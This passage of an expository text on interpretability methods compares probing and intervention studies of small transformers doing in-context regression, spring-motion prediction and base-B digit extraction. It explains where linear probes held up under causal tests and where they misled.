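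Swapping in a different running sum would test more directly whether the new model uses it. If the model reads each digit from the running sum, replacing a running sum of 10 with 23 should change the digit from 0 to 3, and replacing it with 20 should leave the digit at 0. The swap should have no direct effect on later digits, because nothing passes from one position to another after attention in the last block. Each position has to compute its own running sum, including the carry.

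## Two complete studies, one where the probes held up and one where they did not

Two investigations began with a list of candidate intermediates, then used probes, and then interventions. In both, linear probes found the expected quantities. The interventions supported the method suggested by the probes in transformers that predict the motion of a spring, but contradicted the suggested method in a transformer that extracts digits.

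### Learning a rule from examples

The spring study built on earlier work on in-context regression, where each sequence is a list of pairs that follow a hidden rule, y = w · x, with new weights w for every sequence. The transformer receives x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on, and must predict y for the latest x. Its own weights are fixed after training, so whatever it learns about w must be in its activations.

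Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, proved that a transformer could carry out steps of two standard methods for finding w, gradient descent and ridge regression. Both methods use the moment vector, which is the sum of every x multiplied by its y. With single numbers and the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), least squares gives:

```
moment          = 1·2 + 2·4 = 10
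sum of squares  = 1·1 + 2·2 = 5
w               = 10/5 = 2
```

When x has several coordinates, the moment is a vector and a matrix inverse replaces the division.

Their main model had 16 layers and vectors of 512 numbers. On noiseless examples, the squared difference between its predictions and those of least squares was less than 0.01. This doesn't show which method the model uses, because gradient descent reaches the same w if it runs long enough.

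To look for the intermediates, they trained probes on models for a four-dimensional x. Each probe learns a weight α for every token position, averages the activations with these weights, and passes the result to a function F, which is either linear or a network with one hidden layer:

```
prediction = F( sum over positions t of  α_t · W · h_t )
```

Nonlinear probes did better than linear ones. They could predict the moment vector from about layer 7 and the least-squares weights from about layer 12, which is the order the formula requires. Both targets were hard to predict at the input layer.

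The poor scores at the input layer are partly due to the probe's form. At that layer, each position holds only its own x or y. Averaging adds up the x's and the y's separately, so with two or more examples the input to F doesn't determine which y belongs to which x. A good score in a later layer therefore means the model has either multiplied the pairs or brought them together at one position. In the second case, the nonlinear probe could be doing the multiplication.

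As a control, Akyürek and colleagues trained a model on sequences in which every coordinate of w was 1, so it could ignore the examples and add up the coordinates of the latest x. They then gave it sequences with a random w and probed it in the same way. The errors were much larger, so the architecture and the probe alone can't explain the original scores. But the control model doesn't need to store any y, so a model that merely stored the examples would probably also have smaller probe errors than the control.

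Probing for the least-squares weights also does little to distinguish between methods. Four noiseless examples normally determine a four-dimensional w exactly, and after that every correct method gives the same weights. Akyürek and colleagues called their probing evidence preliminary, and they did not intervene on the activations.

### Four criteria and 25 small models

Kantamneni and colleagues studied the simplest version of this task, in which x, y and w are single numbers. They trained 25 transformers, with one to five layers and vectors of 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 numbers. Each had one attention head and no layer normalisation. The journal version, *How Do Transformers Model Physics?* (Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark, 2024), adds that the inputs were raw numbers without token embeddings. A probe therefore can't look up a separate vector for each number, as it can in modular arithmetic.

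The researchers used these models to develop four criteria for deciding whether a model uses a method with a particular intermediate:

1. The activations encode the intermediate.
2. Models perform better when they encode it better.
3. The intermediate explains almost all the variance of the activations at some point in the model.
4. Changing the intermediate inside the model changes the output as the method predicts.

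They call the first two criteria correlational, the third weakly causal and the fourth strongly causal. For the second, they found that as the best models received more examples, both their predictions and their encoding of w improved. Models that use w should show this pattern, but more examples would also make w easier to decode in a model that doesn't use it.

The third criterion requires a reverse probe, which predicts the activations from the intermediate:

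```
h  ≈  A·w + B·w² + C
```

The researcher fits the vectors A, B and C by regression. The w² term covers the models that the Taylor probe had identified as storing w².

A reverse probe measures how much of an activation vector's variance the intermediate explains. Suppose h = (w, 3x), where w and x are independent and have equal variance. An ordinary linear probe predicts w perfectly. The reverse probe explains only the first coordinate, which has 1/10 of the total variance, so its R² is 0.1. For h = (3w, x), its R² would be 0.9. Kantamneni and colleagues argue that a quantity is unlikely to explain most of an activation if the model doesn't use it.

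They also used reverse probes to intervene. For every sequence, they replaced the activation with the vector that the reverse probe predicts for w = 0.5, and then divided the model's output by x to find which w it seemed to be using. The results were:

| Result of setting w to 0.5 | Models |
|---|---|
| The output followed the new value | 4 |
| Partial success, with a linear encoding | 3 |
| Partial success, with outputs for both 0.5 and −0.5 | 2 |
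| Failure | 16 |

In the four successful models, w must affect the output in the predicted way. The 16 failures are harder to interpret. Many of the smaller models did not encode w well, so there may have been nothing to change. But the replacement also removes everything else the vector held, and even a model that uses w might fail without that other information.

The share of variance that w explains does not reliably predict whether the intervention works. In *How Do Transformers "Do" Math?*, a companion study with the same set-up, Kantamneni, Kim and colleagues compare two four-layer models, one with vectors of 2 numbers and one with vectors of 8. In both, w explained the same share of variance, but the intervention worked much better in one than the other. The third criterion therefore can't be an "if and only if" test, although the researchers state it as one.

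### Three ways to predict a spring

Kantamneni and colleagues then applied the criteria to a harmonic oscillator, such as a weight on a spring. A model receives the position x and velocity v at a series of equally spaced times and must predict the next pair. Without friction, the motion follows this equation, where ω sets how fast the spring oscillates:

```
rate of change of (x, v)  =  A · (x, v)

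A = |  0    1 |
    | −ω²   0 |
```

For a time step Δt, they considered three numerical methods:

| Method | How it finds the next point | Intermediate |
|---|---|---|
| Linear multistep | adds up earlier points and their rates of change, with fixed coefficients | AΔt |
| Taylor expansion | applies 1 + AΔt + (AΔt)²/2 + (AΔt)³/6 + ... to the last point, up to some power | (AΔt)ʲ |
| Matrix exponential | multiplies the last point by e^(AΔt) | e^(AΔt) |

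The matrix exponential is the limit of the Taylor expansion. With θ = ωΔt, it is:

```
e^(AΔt) = |  cos θ      sin θ / ω |
          | −ω·sin θ    cos θ     |
```

It is exact for any step, whereas the other two methods need short steps. Take ω = 1 and a spring that starts at rest at x = 1. These are the predicted positions after one step:

| Method | Δt = 0.5 | Δt = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear multistep, using only the last point | 1.00 | 1.00 |
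| Taylor expansion up to the third power | 0.88 | −7.00 |
| Matrix exponential | 0.88 | −0.65 |

In the training data, θ was equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2π, a full period. Half the series therefore had steps longer than half a period, and the approximations are useless for steps that long.

The researchers again trained 25 models and scored each method on the four criteria. For the Taylor expansion, they used the third power as the intermediate, to distinguish it from the multistep method. These are the results without friction:

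| Criterion | Linear multistep | Taylor expansion | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best R² of the probes | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Correlation between encoding and performance | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Best R² of the reverse probes | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Share of models that beat guessing after the intervention | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.72 |

For the last row, they replaced an activation with the reverse probe's prediction from the correct intermediate and checked whether the model could still predict the spring. With the matrix exponential, 18 of the 25 models did better than guessing the average of the data, compared with 11 for each of the other methods. That baseline is easy to beat, but the most successful interventions with the matrix exponential also had errors about ten times smaller than those with the other methods.

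In a stricter version of the test, they multiplied Δt by a random factor, calculated the new intermediate, and inserted the activations that the reverse probe predicted from it. A model that uses the intermediate should then predict the spring's motion as if the time step had changed. They tried this on two models, including the one whose activations the multistep and Taylor intermediates explained best. Changing the matrix exponential intermediate worked best in both, and changing ω gave similar results.

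### How one method makes its rivals decodable

Intermediates from the multistep and Taylor methods got fairly high scores, even though both methods are poor for these data. Kantamneni and colleagues suspected that the scores were by-products of the matrix exponential, e^(AΔt). To test this, they generated synthetic activations from e^(AΔt) alone and ran the multistep and Taylor probes and reverse probes on them. The scores were close to those from the trained models.

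A short calculation shows why the probes succeed. Suppose ω is fixed, θ is uniform over a full period, and the activations contain only sin θ and cos θ. The best linear regression then gets:

```
target Δt:    R² = 6/π²  = 0.61
target Δt³:   R²         = 0.60
```

The first value is the same as for an integer on a circle at frequency 1, because the problem is the same. With varying ω, the trained models score 0.66 and 0.67, which is not much higher.

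The reverse explanation is weaker. If the activations contained only AΔt, a linear probe could recover nothing about cos θ, because θ and cos θ are uncorrelated over a full period. Cos θ fills two of the four entries of e^(AΔt), so AΔt alone can't easily explain the score of 0.84. Several powers of Δt together could approximate the cosine much better, so this calculation does not rule out a Taylor expansion. The main argument against that method is that it predicts badly at long steps.

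The three candidates also leave out at least one exact method. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems* (2025) points out that the motion of a linear oscillator has an exact autoregressive form, meaning that a few earlier positions are enough to calculate the next. Without friction, two are enough:

```
next x = 2·cos θ · (current x) − (previous x)
```

A model could apply the same rule to the velocity and never need sin θ. Its only intermediate would be cos θ, which is also an entry of the matrix exponential. If the score for the matrix is an average over its four entries, a model that held only cos θ would get about 0.5, well below 0.84. Probing each entry separately would distinguish the two methods more directly. Kantamneni and colleagues conclude only that the models likely use the matrix exponential, and they do not rule out that the models also use other methods.

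### Friction and planets

The evidence was weaker for springs that slow down through friction but still oscillate, the underdamped case:

| Criterion | Linear multistep | Taylor expansion | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best R² of the probes | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| Correlation between encoding and performance | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Best R² of the reverse probes | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

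They report no intervention score for this case. Even together, the three intermediates explained less than a quarter of the variance of the activations.

Kantamneni and colleagues suggest several reasons. The models may use a method that was not among the candidates. As the spring comes to rest, a rough method is good enough, and the intermediates did become harder to decode later in the series. Friction also adds more varying numbers to each matrix. The researchers had also shortened the steps to at most 1/13 of a period so that the motion would not die out too soon. At short steps e^(AΔt) is close to 1 + AΔt, so it is harder for linear probes to separate the matrix exponential from the multistep method.

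Damped models trained only on oscillating springs could also predict springs with so much friction that they return to rest without oscillating. The formulas for the two kinds of motion look different, but the same numerical step works for both. Their success suggests that the models use some numerical method, but it doesn't show which one.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), a later study, found that a transformer can predict planets' orbits accurately without using the method a physicist would expect. When the researchers trained the model further to predict the force on a planet, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravitation, and the law changed depending on which part of the data they used.

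*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the problem to the inputs. The orbit model divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each one its own embedding, initially random. After training, a linear probe on these embeddings could predict the coordinate with an R² of only 0.86. The model therefore represented the planet's position only roughly, and it needed an accurate position to calculate a force that depends on distance.

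Liu and colleagues then used continuous coordinates and varied how far back the transformer could attend. With a long context, it fitted an ellipse to all the earlier points, as Kepler did, while with a short context it represented forces, as in Newton's mechanics. Transformers that differ only in context length can therefore learn different methods for the same task. Similarly, the conclusion about the spring applies to the models that Kantamneni and colleagues trained and may not apply to other transformers that predict springs.

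### Extracting a digit in any base

Darade and Thorat tested whether their transformer, which reports the digit at position D of a number N in base B, follows the steps of the formula for that digit. For N = 500, B = 7 and D = 2, the steps are:

```
B^D                 = 7²           = 49
N / B^D             = 500 / 49     = 10.2
rounded down                       = 10
remainder modulo B  = 10 mod 7     = 3
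```

In base 7, 500 is 1313, and the digit at position 2, counting from 0 on the right, is indeed 3.

N ranged from 0 to 999 and B from 2 to 30. The researchers trained three transformers with different random seeds, each with ten blocks and vectors of 384 numbers. They tested them on combinations of N and B that had not occurred in training. The models got 99.83% of the answers right on average, and two of the three made no mistakes. The probes found every quantity in the formula:

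| Target | Where the probe did best | R² of the probe | R² from N, B and D directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| B^D | token for D, after block 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| N/B^D, exact or rounded down | token for D, after block 3 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Final digit | second output position, after block 10 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

The last column, from a linear regression on the three input numbers, shows that the high probe scores don't come from simple correlations with the inputs. The order of the blocks also fits the formula, with the power first, then the quotient, then the answer.

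Untrained copies of the models gave a warning. Some of the intermediates were almost as easy to decode there as after training. Darade and Thorat calculated how much of the gap between the untrained score and a perfect score training had closed:

```
gain = (R² trained − R² untrained) / (1 − R² untrained)
```

The gain was 98% for B^D after the first block and 89% for the answer after the last. For the quotients at the token for D, the average gain was never more than 33%. With a gain of 33%, a trained score of 0.95 would correspond to an untrained score of about 0.93.

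### Why the quotient is easy to decode

The definition of the task helps explain these scores. When D is 0, B^D is 1 and the quotient is N itself, which can be as large as 999. At higher positions the quotient is much smaller. Take base 16, with N equally likely to be any number from 0 to 999 and D equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3. Consider a rule that never divides:

```
predict N if D = 0
predict 0 otherwise
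```

This rule has an R² of 0.995 for N/B^D, because almost all the variance comes from the cases where D is 0. In base 2, where the quotient shrinks more slowly as D grows, the same rule gets about 0.68, but 21 of the 29 bases are 10 or larger.

A linear regression on N, B and D can't follow the rule, because it can't use N for some values of D and ignore it for others. In the base-16 example it gets an R² of 0.53, close to the 0.50 that Darade and Thorat report for their data. A nonlinear layer can do this even with random weights, which may be why the untrained models did so well. A score of 0.96 is therefore weak evidence that the model divides. Leaving out the cases with D = 0, or using the logarithm of the quotient as the target, would make the test harder.

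The perfect score for B^D may come from a lookup, if the first block gives each combination of B and D a recognisable vector. The probing data for each model contained only ten bases, which allow at most 58 combinations, far fewer than the vectors' 384 dimensions. The same combinations occurred in both the training and test data.

### Cutting the route from D to the output

To find out what the model uses, Darade and Thorat first blocked the output positions from attending to the token for D. They did this in some blocks and left all other attention unchanged. These are the average accuracies:

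| Blocks in which attention to D was cut | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.83% |
| 1 | 99.83% |
| 1–2 | 73.08% |
| 1–3 | 55.85% |
| 1–10 | 32.06% |
| 5–10 | 99.75% |
| 3–10 | 91.04% |
| 2–10 | 35.06% |

The model still gets about a third of the answers right without this route. This is plausible for a model that has to guess which digit to report, because in bases of 10 or more there are at most four positions to choose from, and the same digit can occur at more than one.

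The output depends most on attention in block 2, which reads the vector at D as it leaves block 1. Attention in blocks 5 to 10 hardly matters. Cutting the route can't show whether it carries the quotient or only D, because the quotient is already fairly decodable after block 1. The quotient is easiest to decode after block 3, though, so later readings would probably matter more if the output needed the quotient from this position.

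### Patching one input at a time

Patching can separate these possibilities. The researchers ran the model on a source prompt and a donor prompt. In the source run, they replaced the keys and values that the output positions read from the token for D with those from the donor run. Keys determine how much attention a position receives, and values determine what it passes on. Everything else in the run stayed the same, including the residual stream at D.

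Each donor differed from the source in only one of N, B and D, and had a different answer. Take the source N = 500, B = 7, D = 2, with the answer 3. The possible contents of the route lead to different predictions:

| Donor | If the route carries the quotient | If it carries B^D | If it carries only D |
|---|---|---|---|
| N = 900 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| B = 9 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| D = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With N = 900, for example, the quotient rounded down is 18, and 18 mod 7 is 4.

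The results matched the last column. When Darade and Thorat patched the route in every block, donors that differed only in N or only in B changed none of the answers. When the donor differed only in D, 99.84% of the answers became the donor's. Patching only block 2 changed an average of 68% of the answers, ranging from 43% to 81% across the three models.

Probes can therefore decode the quotient and B^D at the token for D, but the output does not depend on the copies there. Darade and Thorat suggest that these copies may arise because a transformer uses the same weights at every position. Processing that helps to combine N, B and D at the output may produce similar quantities at other positions, where the model does not use them.

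The training data probably encouraged this arrangement. Every example appeared in all six orders of N, B and D, and each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The D token can therefore receive both N and B only when it comes last, in two of the six orders. A model that calculated the quotient at D would need another method for the other four. The probes and patches used prompts with D last, where the quotient can exist at D. A model trained on a single order might make more use of the quotient.

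### What reaches the output

The model could still combine N, B and D somewhere else before the output. Darade and Thorat looked for such a place by working backwards from the output positions and keeping the attention routes whose removal reduced accuracy. The resulting circuit used about 28% of the possible connections between positions and still got 93.4% of the answers right. The three models' circuits contained 18 different connections in total, and 17 of them occurred in all three.

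In this circuit, N, B and D mostly travel separately to the output positions, and the first output position also passes information to the second. The researchers repeated the search with nine combinations of thresholds in each of the three models. Only 3 of the 27 searches added a connection between the routes before the output, each time from the marker for N to the marker for B. A search of this kind can miss a route that has a backup, because removing either one alone does little harm. The full models were also about 6 percentage points more accurate than the circuits, so the omitted routes contribute to accuracy.

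Darade and Thorat did not work out how the output positions combine the three inputs. The model might calculate a power and a quotient there, or it might do something else. Their result rules out the copies at the token for D as the source of the answer, but it does not rule out the formula as a whole. Swapping the part of an output activation that represents the quotient would test whether the model uses the formula at the output positions. If the model takes the remainder of a quotient there, replacing 10 with 18 in the example should change the answer from 3 to 4.

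### The evidence behind each conclusion

The studies had done different tests by the time they reached their conclusions:

| | Akyürek and colleagues | Kantamneni and colleagues, spring | Darade and Thorat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | gradient descent and ridge regression | three numerical methods | the steps of one formula |
| Check on the probes | a model that did not need the examples | synthetic activations from one method | regression on the inputs, and untrained models |
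| Intervention | none | replaced activations, with correct and altered values | cut attention, and patched from donors |
| Main question left open | whether the model uses the decoded quantities | whether an untested method fits as well | how the output positions find the digit |

Probe scores were higher in the study where the probes did not hold up. Darade and Thorat's probes reached 0.96 and 1.00, but the output did not use the probed quantities from the places where the probes found them. In the other study, the probe for the matrix exponential reached only 0.84, but changing the matrix exponential altered the predictions roughly as it should.

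The spring study's scores were more informative because it compared three methods, and the same probes gave the other two lower scores on the same activations. Darade and Thorat's probes tested only one candidate formula, so a high score could not show that it fit better than an alternative. Their patching test did compare alternatives, because the quotient, B^D and D alone each predicted a different answer.
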